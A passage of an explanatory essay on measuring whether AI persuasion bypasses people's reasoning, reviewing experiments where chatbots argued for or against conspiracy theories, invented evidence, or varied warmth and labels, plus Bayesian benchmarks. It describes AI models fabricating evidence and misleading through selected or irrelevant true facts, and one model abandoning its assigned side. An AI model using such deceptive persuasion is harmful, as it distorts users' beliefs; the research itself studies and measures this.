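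Attitudes may also change differently from factual beliefs. Costello describes an experiment with an AI version of deep canvassing, in which a canvasser holds a long, empathic conversation to reduce prejudice. The AI version reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations compared with a control group. Resentment of immigrants depends only partly on factual beliefs, so the conclusion that facts are what persuade people may apply only to beliefs that facts could settle.

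### Letting the AI invent its evidence

If people will not change their minds without evidence, an AI could try giving them false evidence. Researchers tested this in four experiments, reported in 2026, with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. A computer assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants sent the AI four or five messages on average, usually over five to ten minutes, and then rated their belief again.

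The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse as little as possible. The researchers told it to build the most compelling case it could and argue like a confident expert, and they allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. Neither experiment detected a difference in strength between the two directions.

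The experiments had no control group with a neutral conversation, so some of the 13.6-point or 12.1-point change could come from people reconsidering their first answer. But the difference of about 26 points between the groups is reliable, because the computer assigned people at random.

The researchers had language models extract each of the AI's claims and check it against information on the web. Each claim received a score from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and anything below 40 counted as false. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims in favour of a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against one. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points, since an AI can mislead people by selecting true statements.

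This makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from made-up evidence. None of the four experiments included an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory without offering any evidence. *Just the facts* suggests that such an AI would fail, but its participants already believed their theories, and undecided people may be easier to sway with a confident tone.

Listeners' opinions of the AI might show whether they noticed that something was wrong, but the researchers report conflicting results. In the first two experiments, listeners rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory more favourably, and the researchers conclude that people found its arguments stronger and its information newer. But in their pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theory scored 0.23 standard deviations higher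 on a combined rating of argument strength, informativeness, collaborativeness and impartiality.

The later experiments may have reversed the pattern, or one of the two statements may have the direction backwards. Either way, the ratings offer little sign that listeners were detecting lies. If they had been, the debunking AI's advantage in the pooled analysis would probably have been larger in conversations with more false claims, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that it was.

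### Holding the AI to the truth

The third experiment repeated the second, except that GPT-4o had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The AI arguing against the conspiracy theories lowered belief by 10.98 points, about as much as before. The AI arguing for them raised it by only 4.55 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 6.6.

One cause was that the AI sometimes abandoned its side. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average for the remaining 85.2%, written as *x*, follows from

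0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55,

which gives about 7.8 points. Compared with the 13.6 points of the first experiment, weaker persuasion by an AI that stayed on its side accounts for nearly 6 of the 9 points lost, and changes of side for a little over 3. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the AI's failure to follow its instructions, but on this rough calculation the weaker case mattered more.

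An AI that can't invent evidence for a false theory has less to say in its favor, and people were less convinced by what was left. This could happen without listeners catching the AI in a lie. Psychologists look for the same pattern when they compare strong and weak arguments.

The comparison is between experiments, though, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful AI or the one that could invent evidence. Participants in the third experiment were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two. The researchers also label all the third experiment's results exploratory because they had not preregistered it separately.

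In the fourth experiment, the researchers again allowed models to invent evidence, and compared four that were among the most capable at the time. The table shows what happened when they told each one to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
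| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so its listeners believed the theory less afterward. This drop was due to the model's behavior rather than the listeners' ability to see through it. The other three models could all persuade in both directions. When they argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 (Grok) and 25.3 (Gemini).

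The table doesn't establish whether false claims make an AI less persuasive. Only three models mostly followed their instructions, and they also differ in style, length and willingness to comply. Among them, Gemini had the largest share of false claims and raised belief the least, but Grok's share was nearly as high and its effect was close to Claude's.

### Apparent evidence and truth

Together, the two programmes show that people can respond to evidence regardless of whether it is true. *Apparent evidence* is a claim, true or false, that would support a conclusion if it were true. A medical trial that an AI has invented is apparent evidence for a vaccine, just as a real trial is.

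The strong-versus-weak measure can be adapted to cover each kind of response:

response to apparent evidence = Δ(evidence) − Δ(no evidence)

response to truth = Δ(true evidence) − Δ(equally plausible false evidence)

Suppose the daughter asking about the shingles vaccine would move 20 points after reading about a real trial, 20 points after reading about an invented trial with the same reported results, and 2 points after an appeal with no evidence. Apparent evidence would then move her 18 points more than an appeal without it, and whether the evidence was true would make no difference. *Just the facts* estimates the effect of apparent evidence. None of the experiments cleanly estimates the effect of truth, because the AIs that argued for and against a conspiracy theory differed in their conclusions and material as well as in how many of their claims were false.

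One interpretation is that people like the daughter reason properly from false premises. She could not tell the two trials apart during the conversation, and a flawless reasoner with the same information would have changed their view just as much. If the false evidence is as plausible to her as the true evidence, her score of zero is due to her information and is not a sign of poor reasoning. When a jury convicts because of a forged laboratory report, people blame the forger and don't usually think that the jurors failed to deliberate.

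On this interpretation, the AI in the first experiment deceived its listeners by engaging their reason. This is a problem for anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason. El-Sayed and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation, and most people would surely say that a chatbot that invents medical trials is manipulating its users. But a test based on argument strength would show a large gap for that chatbot, and so would classify it as non-manipulative.

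The other interpretation is that a process that can't distinguish fabricated facts from real ones isn't responsive to reasons in the sense that matters. An invented trial only appears to give the daughter a reason to think the vaccine will help her father. If she would have believed the same thing whether the trial was real or made up, her belief did not depend on the merits of what she was told. In the first experiment, for example, two people with the same doubts about the same theory could both listen carefully, and which of them ended up nearer the truth depended on which AI the computer had picked for them.

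But the daughter would also have believed the real trial if she had read about it, so if believing the invented one shows that her reason was bypassed, believing the real one would show it too. The same goes for nearly everything people learn from doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias, because few people could spot a competent fake. If a standard counts all of this as bypassing reason, it can't separate manipulation from ordinary teaching.

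A defender of the stricter standard can answer that people don't rely on their own judgement alone. A doctor who invents trials may lose her licence, and a newspaper that prints a false figure may have to correct it, so people's trust in them depends indirectly on whether they tell the truth. Someone talking to a chatbot for six minutes inside a survey has much less of this protection. On this version of the argument, the belief is unresponsive to truth because there is no outside check on what the chatbot says, rather than because the listener reasons badly.

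This is a reasonable point about how people should design and oversee AI systems, but it changes what a test has to measure. Experiments on listeners can test whether they weighed what they were told, and so far it seems that they largely did, at least for factual beliefs about conspiracy theories. Fact-checkers can use the transcript to check whether what the listeners were told was true, without measuring anyone's beliefs. An AI can pass one check and fail the other, so a single combined score would hide the difference between a chatbot that lies and one that flatters.

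### Does truth have any advantage with listeners?

In the first two experiments, very large changes of belief, such as shifts of 40 points or more, were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, although the average effects suggest that truth gave the AI no advantage. The fourth experiment also found more of these large changes when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory. Where the averages were similar, this means that debunking moved some people a long way and others rather little.

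Perhaps true evidence occasionally settles a question, while fabricated evidence rarely does. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory because of one puzzling detail may abandon it altogether when the AI explains that detail, whereas a fabricated document does not rule out the official account. But people may also find it easier to reject an extraordinary claim completely than to accept one completely, whatever the evidence.

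Debunking also had a larger effect than promoting the theories on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by less than 9 points with each model, and neither increase was statistically significant.

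The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, listeners may be better at telling true claims from false ones than their belief ratings show, and may use that ability when something is at stake. However, debunking made people less willing to share conspiracy theories even when it had not changed their belief in them. They seem more likely to have been reminded that such theories are embarrassing than to have judged the evidence.

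Across the four experiments, people who said beforehand that they trusted AI moved further in whichever direction it argued. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 5.4 points wider. These people gave the AI more weight even when it was misleading them, though it would be sensible to give more weight to a source they had found reliable. Frequent users of AI moved less, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes.

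In all of these comparisons, the true side of the argument was nearly always the side against the conspiracy, though some participants chose the disputed theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Any advantage for debunking could therefore come from truth or from a general reluctance to endorse conspiracies. Researchers could separate the two by having an AI argue for and against little-known conspiracies that really happened. If large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued *for* the conspiracy, truth would be the better explanation.

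## How far should a reasonable listener have changed their mind?

Comparing what people believe with and without evidence shows whether their beliefs depend on the reasons they heard, but not whether they changed their minds by the right amount. A listener who becomes almost certain after hearing about one small trial has responded to evidence but overreacted to it. If a chatbot's confident manner encouraged the overreaction, comparing her responses to strong and weak arguments could miss the problem, because she would still have changed her mind less after hearing about a worse trial. Detecting the overreaction requires an estimate of how much the evidence should have changed her mind.

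### Bayes' rule

Suppose the daughter asking about the shingles vaccine gives a probability this time instead of an agreement rating, because nobody knows what probability a rating of 60 out of 100 stands for. Before the conversation, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the vaccine would do her father more good than harm. The chatbot then describes a favourable trial result. She thinks such a result would turn up 80% of the time if the vaccine would help him and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so for her this result has a ratio of 80/20 = 4.

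Bayes' rule gives the probability she should end with. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Her odds beforehand were 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 63%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 fathers like hers, the vaccine would help 30, and 24 of them would get the favourable result. So would 14 of the other 70, which means 24 of the 38 favourable results, or 63%, would be correct.

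But suppose she ends the conversation at 85%. Those are odds of 5.67, about 13 times her starting odds, so she has updated as if the likelihood ratio were 13. She may have double counted the evidence because the chatbot described one trial in two ways and she took it for two. Two independent trials with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 16 and would take her to 87%, close to where she ended up.

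### Overreaction and underreaction

Economists usually measure such departures with a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each term then gets its own slope:

log(odds after) = *a* + *d* × log(odds before) + *c* × log(likelihood ratio).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *c* = 1, *d* = 1 and *a* = 0. People with *c* above 1 treat evidence as stronger than it is, and people with *c* below 1 treat it as weaker. People with *d* below 1 give too little weight to their starting beliefs, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If the daughter gave her starting belief its proper weight, her *c* is log(13.2)/log(4), or about 1.9.

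Her answers alone can't establish that figure, because a *c* of only 1.25 would also have taken her to 85% if she had ignored her starting belief (*d* = 0). Separating the two slopes requires many listeners who start from different beliefs and hear evidence of different strengths.

The constant *a* also matters for a test of bypassing. Suppose a chatbot makes every listener feel guilty, and the guilt raises their log odds by the same amount whether the evidence is good or poor. The slope *c* could still be 1, because the listeners distinguish good evidence from poor as well as they should. The guilt would show up in the constant, so a researcher who reported only the slope would miss it.

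### Arguments and their sources

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have applied Bayes' rule to everyday arguments, most fully in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They treat an argument's conclusion as a hypothesis and its reasons as evidence, so the argument's strength is how much it *should* change a reasonable person's belief. This avoids the circularity that O'Keefe found in research on persuasion, where an argument counted as strong if people responded well to it.

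Their account explains why two arguments of the same form can differ in strength. Textbooks often list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, as in "nobody has found any side effects, so the drug is safe." Suppose that researchers would have found a side effect 95% of the time if there were one. Finding nothing is then 20 times as probable if the drug is safe than if it isn't (1/0.05). If they would have found it only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 1.1, and finding nothing is almost no evidence that the drug is safe. Oaksford and Hahn's experiments suggest that people recognise the difference, since participants found such arguments more convincing when more tests had come back clear.

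The daughter should also consider how reliable the chatbot is, since she has only its report of the trial result. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot would have reported good news whatever the trial had found. The probability of hearing the report is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if the vaccine would help, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and she should end up 39% confident that the vaccine would help, rather than 63%.

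Many persuasion researchers think about sources differently from Hahn and Oaksford. In the comprehensive-exam experiment, people relied on an expert source as a cue when they weren't examining the arguments. For Hahn and Oaksford, a listener who gives more weight to an expert may be using relevant evidence correctly. A source label therefore bypasses reason if it moves people further than the source's reliability warrants, not merely if it makes a message more persuasive, though it may be difficult to work out how reliable a particular AI is.

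### Where the numbers come from

In real conversations, the likelihood ratios aren't given. One solution is to ask the listeners. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 896 people that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital and that one was a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that each was the doctor. They then learned a fact about either the man or the woman, such as that the man had performed surgery, and estimated the chances again.

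Participants also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery, which gave the researchers a likelihood ratio for each participant. From these answers the researchers calculated the probability each participant should have reached. When the man had performed surgery, the calculated probability that he was the doctor averaged 87.7%, and participants reported an average of 86.4%. When the woman had performed surgery, the averages were 72.2% and 78.0%.

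People were therefore close to the benchmark on average, at least when they were given one simple fact and nobody was trying to persuade them. But the method tests only whether people's conclusions fit their own assumptions. A listener who wrongly believes that harmful vaccines almost never get favourable trial results could still match the benchmark exactly.

Extreme answers also cause problems. In each of the surgery groups, up to about 40% of participants said that nurses never perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the calculated probability 100%. The logarithm of the ratio is then infinite too, so before running a regression, researchers must either drop these participants or replace their zeros with small numbers. Less extreme answers near the ends of the scale still have a large influence, because moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, just as moving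 from 50% to 67% does.

Asking people to estimate likelihoods can also change their final answers. Cao and colleagues had some participants estimate the likelihoods first and others last. Vitali and Banaji (2026) reanalysed the data in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* and found that the order moderately affected the final probabilities people reported. Someone who has just thought about how often nurses perform surgery may reason more carefully than she otherwise would. An experiment on a chatbot could avoid this by including a group who give only their starting and final probabilities.

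Researchers can also ask people who never spoke to the chatbot to rate the evidence. These raters have no conclusion to defend, and averaging several ratings of the same claim cancels out some of their errors. But they may know things that the listener doesn't. A doctor who has read three other trials of the vaccine would assign a different ratio to the new one, and the daughter isn't unreasonable for lacking that knowledge. The raters should therefore have about the same background as the listeners.

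Language models would be cheaper raters, but the evidence on older ones isn't encouraging. Vitali and Banaji gave the hospital problem to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In at least 99% of trials, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery, which made the ratio infinite. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models judging simulated court cases roughly followed Bayes' rule, but became much less likely to convict when strong evidence was followed by weak evidence, even though order makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Anyone using a model as a rater should check it on problems with known answers.

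Even random errors in the estimated ratios flatten the fitted relationship between evidence and belief, so the estimate of *c* comes out too low. Listeners who overreact to a chatbot could then appear to respond correctly.

### Information that should change nothing

The difficulty of estimating likelihood ratios largely disappears when information is irrelevant to the claim. Its ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the listener's belief should not change, and any change is an error. Researchers only have to show that the information is irrelevant, without judging how strong an argument is.

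Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, ran this test with 379 participants at the University of Siena. Most of them read about a series of thefts in a small town, committed by one of two suspects. Over ten rounds, they received clues and used a slider to report how likely each suspect was to be guilty, earning more money the closer they came to the truth. A computer drew the clues at random, and participants knew the probabilities. In each round, there was a 45% chance that the clue pointed to the real thief, a 30% chance that it pointed to the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance that it named neither.

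A clue against a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 45/30 = 1.5. A clue that named neither suspect was equally likely whoever was guilty, so its ratio was 1. Two such clues were that the stolen items included an antique necklace and that the mayor had offered a reward.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the task. The *Story* group received all the clues. The *Story No Info* group read the same story, but a message saying there was no new information replaced each irrelevant clue. The *Urn* group tried to work out which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from, with white balls in place of the irrelevant clues. The table shows what people did after an irrelevant signal or a no-information message.

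| Group | How often people changed their estimate | Average size of change | People whose reports best fitted a rule of returning to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Urn | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Story No Info | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

People in the *Story* group often moved to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues pointed strongly to one suspect. Someone who began at 50% should be at about 84% after seeing four more clues against one suspect than the other. At that point, the share of people who returned to 50% was 28 percentage points higher after an irrelevant clue in the *Story* group than after a no-information message in the *Story No Info* group. The comparison between the story and the urn is less clear. People changed their estimates more often and by larger amounts in the story, but the groups did not differ reliably in how often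 people returned to exactly 50% after the same balance of clues.

These returns to 50% seem to have lasted. When the next real clue arrived, people's estimates were on average close to what Bayes' rule would give someone starting from 50%, and far from what it would give someone who had returned to their earlier belief. Albertazzi and colleagues then simulated people who behaved this way over longer investigations. The median simulated person needed 42 signals to become 95% sure when there were no irrelevant clues, and 74 when there were.

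An AI could exploit this without telling a lie. A chatbot that wanted to protect a guilty company would not have to argue that it was innocent, since true but irrelevant details might be enough to keep people undecided. A fact-checker would approve every sentence. (This test would not detect an AI that misled people by selecting *relevant* facts.)

A change after irrelevant information doesn't prove that something bypassed a person's reason. People in the *Story No Info* group changed their estimates more than 60% of the time after hearing nothing new, perhaps because they were reconsidering earlier clues or had moved the slider imprecisely. The irrelevant clues account only for the difference between the groups, about 9 percentage points. Some people may also have chosen 50% out of caution, since the payment rule gave that answer 75 of a possible 100 points whoever was guilty. That would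 appeal to anyone who had begun to doubt the stated probabilities.

In conversation, it is also harder to make sure that a remark is irrelevant, because listeners usually assume that people mention things for a reason. If a chatbot brings up the age of the father's clinic, the daughter may wonder what that has to do with the vaccine. She might even reasonably become less confident. When a reference letter praises only a candidate's punctuality, readers infer that the writer had nothing better to say, and she could infer the same about a chatbot that argues for a vaccine by describing the clinic's history. Albertazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by having a computer choose the clues at random, which participants knew.

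Earlier studies found different responses to irrelevant evidence. In 1977, Troutman and Shanteau found that uninformative draws from an urn pulled people's estimates towards 50%, but in 2004 LaBella and Koehler found that people mostly ignored such draws when shown them one at a time. A chatbot test would therefore need its own comparison group, which has the same conversation without the irrelevant remarks.

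Some experiments already include a cruder version of the check. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" and then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-5. The control group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, so any change in their ratings can't have come from evidence about the claim. People who discussed the claim changed their ratings significantly more, though the reported totals imply that the control group had only nine people.

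Moore and colleagues also asked participants to rate their belief after every message, not only at the end. About half hardly moved, while the rest moved far early on and then drifted partway back. Researchers could combine such ratings with likelihood ratios to calculate how far each message should have moved someone and identify which message produced an overreaction.

### Comparing the AI with a neutral presentation

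People depart from Bayes' rule even when nobody is trying to influence them. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave a well-known example in 1968. One urn contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Most people say there is a 70% or 80% chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn, but the correct answer is 97%. Their *c* is between about 0.25 and 0.4. Pooled results from sixteen papers on similar problems give an average *c* of about 0.2 overall and about 0.4 in experiments that paid people for accuracy.

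Yet people sometimes overreact to weak evidence. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people overreacted slightly to samples when choosing between two nearly identical possibilities, and underreacted a lot when the possibilities were very different. Participants in *Fooling Yourself* also overreacted to the clues that named a suspect, each of which was fairly weak. A slope above 1 is therefore not a sign of manipulation by itself, and two chatbots can produce different slopes merely because one used weaker evidence.

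The slope can also depend on whether the evidence agrees with what someone already thinks. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged images and then saw an AI's recommendation. When the AI agreed with a belief they already held firmly enough, they hardly changed it on average, although agreement from a reasonably accurate source should have made them more confident. They changed their beliefs more when the AI disagreed. So a chatbot that mostly contradicted its users could seem to influence them more than one that mostly agreed, even if both presented evidence in the same way.

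As in the strong-versus-weak test, it is better to compare the chatbot's listeners with people who read the same evidence on a plain page. Suppose readers in the daughter's position end at 50%, which corresponds to a *c* of about 0.6. If the chatbot's listeners end at 85%, they are well above both the readers' 50% and the 63% given by Bayes' rule, so something about the conversation has probably added to the effect of the evidence.

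A chatbot whose listeners end at exactly 63% is harder to judge. Their final belief is reasonable, but the chatbot moved them 13 points further than the plain page did. It may have corrected their usual underreaction by explaining what the trial result meant, as a good teacher would. Or it may have frightened them by an amount that happened to produce the right answer. Varying the strength of the evidence would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a good explanation should have more effect when the trial is strong, while fear might add the same amount whether the trial is strong or weak.

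### When the AI changes the likelihoods

Listeners who give their likelihoods after the conversation may be repeating what the AI told them. Suppose the chatbot assures the daughter, without good grounds, that a harmful vaccine would almost never produce a result like this one. She now puts the likelihoods at 95% and 7%, a ratio of about 13.6, and her final belief of 85% fits Bayes' rule almost perfectly. The regression would give a *c* of 1 because the chatbot influenced the likelihoods that the researchers used as their standard.

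One remedy is to ask people in advance how they would change their minds. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy as they watched it answer questions. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. They also said what their new estimate would be if that answer was right, and if it was wrong.

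These answers show how firmly someone holds a belief. For example, a person who says 60% now, 64% after a correct answer and 54% after a wrong one is reasoning as if she had already seen the AI answer nine questions. The researchers could then calculate how far each later answer should move her. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

In a persuasion experiment, researchers could describe several possible trial results to the daughter before she talks to the chatbot, and ask how far each would change her mind. If she says a result like the one in the trial would take her to about 60%, but she ends at 85% after the chatbot describes it, the gap can't be due to likelihoods the chatbot supplied. The method works only for evidence the researchers can anticipate. It may also make her stick to her predictions for consistency, which would hide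 some of the chatbot's influence.

A change in someone's likelihoods can also be reasonable. If the chatbot correctly explains that neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had received the vaccine, the daughter has good reason to think that a favourable result is less likely to be a fluke, so her likelihood ratio should rise. Researchers who find that a conversation has changed people's likelihoods therefore need to read the transcript and check whether the explanation was true.

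### Opposite and parallel reactions

Two people can react to the same evidence in opposite ways and both be rational. Suppose two sisters start at 30% and a chatbot recommends the vaccine to both. The first thinks the chatbot usually recommends treatments that work, so she assigns the recommendation a likelihood ratio of 4 and should rise to 63%. The second thinks the company behind the chatbot promotes its weakest products hardest, so she assigns the recommendation a ratio of 2/3 and should fall to 22%.

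The sisters react in opposite ways because they hold different prior beliefs about the company. Different prior beliefs about the vaccine alone could not produce this result, because a ratio above 1 raises anyone's probability. Researchers need to ask about background beliefs, such as those about the company, before they treat opposite reactions as evidence of bias or manipulation.

Opposite reactions may also be less common than people think. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed many survey experiments and found that people on different sides of political questions usually change their views in the same direction, and by about the same amount, after receiving the same information. This suggests that people don't simply reject evidence that favours the other side.

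Parallel movement shows that people moved in the direction of the information, but not that they moved by the right amount. If supporters and opponents of a carbon tax each move 5 points towards it, the information may have justified a change of 1 point or of 20. An appeal to guilt could also move both groups by 5 points. Equal changes also don't mean that both groups gave the evidence equal weight. Someone whose confidence in a claim rises from 30% to 40% has treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, whereas for someone who goes from 85% to 95% the ratio is about 3.4. Many of the experiments measured support for policies, which depends partly on people's values, so there may be no correct size for the change.

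## Does the same content persuade more when an AI delivers it differently?

To calculate how far a message should move someone, researchers have to estimate the strength of its evidence. They can avoid this by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving both the same claims and evidence. The messages differ only in a *delivery cue*, which is any other feature of a message, such as its source label, tone, fluency or apparent confidence. If one group's views change more, the difference can't be due to better reasons.

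This reverses the comparison between strong and weak arguments. For a warm and a neutral version of a message,

delivery effect = Δ(warm) − Δ(neutral).

Suppose the woman asking about the shingles vaccine would shift her view by 20 points after a warm message and by 12 after a neutral one with the same content. Then 8 of the 20 points would depend on warmth. The other 12 may come from the evidence or from cues that both versions share, such as fluent writing. A delivery effect of zero would therefore show only that the cue the researchers varied made no difference.

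### Checking that the content stayed the same

It is easy to change the content by accident when rewriting a message. Here are two versions of a message about an invented trial.

- **Neutral:** "In a trial of people over 70, the vaccine prevented about nine in ten cases of shingles. Most side effects passed within three days. The trial excluded people with weakened immune systems."
- **Warm:** "It's kind of you to look into this for your dad! In a trial of people over 70, the vaccine prevented about nine in ten cases of shingles. Most side effects passed within three days. The trial excluded people with weakened immune systems. I'm happy to go through any of it with you."

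To check the two versions, someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose lists every factual claim each one makes about the vaccine. Both lists should contain the same three claims, about how well the vaccine worked, how long side effects lasted and who was left out of the trial. Comparing the number of claims is not enough, because a rewrite can drop one claim and add another. If the warm version had ended with "so he'll be perfectly safe", it would have added a claim that the trial doesn't support.

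Confidence is harder to vary than warmth without changing the content, because a hedge is often part of the claim. "The vaccine prevents shingles" is a stronger claim than "the vaccine might prevent shingles". *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring detail and confidence separately. It measures detail by counting key facts, citations and statistics, and confidence by whether a response contains hedges such as "possibly" or definitive wording such as "clearly". Researchers can use such counts to confirm that a confident version contains no more evidence than a hesitant one, but they still have to read both versions to see whether the claims themselves have become stronger.

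### Telling people that the AI is human

People may accept an AI's arguments because they think machines are impartial, or because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that most experts would reject. Each person had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which used facts to argue against the belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", using an interface designed so that the expert could plausibly be human. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a neutral or a human-like style.

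Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The data strongly favoured a statistical model that ignored both, though this doesn't rule out a small effect. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the confidence interval for the label's effect would extend about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate.

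A null result would mean little if nobody had believed the label. When participants in the expert group later described the conversation, 45% used words that implied a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI's facts and evidence persuaded people. Their experiment shows that the AI could persuade people without being seen as an AI. But both groups received the same kind of facts in equally fluent prose, so comparing them can't show whether the facts or the fluency mattered. *Just the facts* provides stronger evidence that the facts mattered, because an AI told to persuade without counterevidence had no detectable effect. The two labels in Boissin and colleagues' experiment may also have given the arguments similar authority. A label such as "a student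 practising for a debate" might have made them less persuasive.

A later experiment did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Those in the two debunking groups debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told one group that they were debating an AI, and the other that they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-like tone so that the messages would not differ systematically. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people told they were debating an AI and by nearly 13 among those told it was a human.

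The study probably overestimates the gap. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which they could do only in the human-label group, leaving about 182 people there. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the group's average drop to about 8.7 points and the gap to less than 2. They may have changed their minds somewhat, but people suspicious enough to doubt that their partner was human may well have been harder to persuade. The supposed humans also replied after artificial delays, so the label was not the only difference in delivery.

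Labels that only disclose that an AI is involved seem to do little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found this for written messages, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found it for conversations about British policy issues. In the second study, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so almost nobody learned anything new from the label.

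### Warmth and confidence

People might expect warmth, more than any other cue, to persuade someone without giving them a reason. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people and a scenario about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Participants first read experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that used the same pre-written counterarguments with everyone. The warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The study also varied whether the assistant explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

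The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did references to the participant's background alone. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. If neither cue had any effect, chance would produce differences as large as the two 7-point ones only about 3% of the time, but an unexpected pattern like this needs replication. The cues made no detectable difference to decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it afterwards.

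People can fail to weigh reasons just as much when delivery makes an argument less persuasive as when it makes it more persuasive. A resident who dismisses a sound argument about flood barriers because it comes with a smiling face has let something irrelevant affect her judgement. However, the content may also have changed slightly. The background references made replies about 21 words longer, and the added analogies were unrelated to the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments, much as the irrelevant clues did in *Fooling Yourself*.

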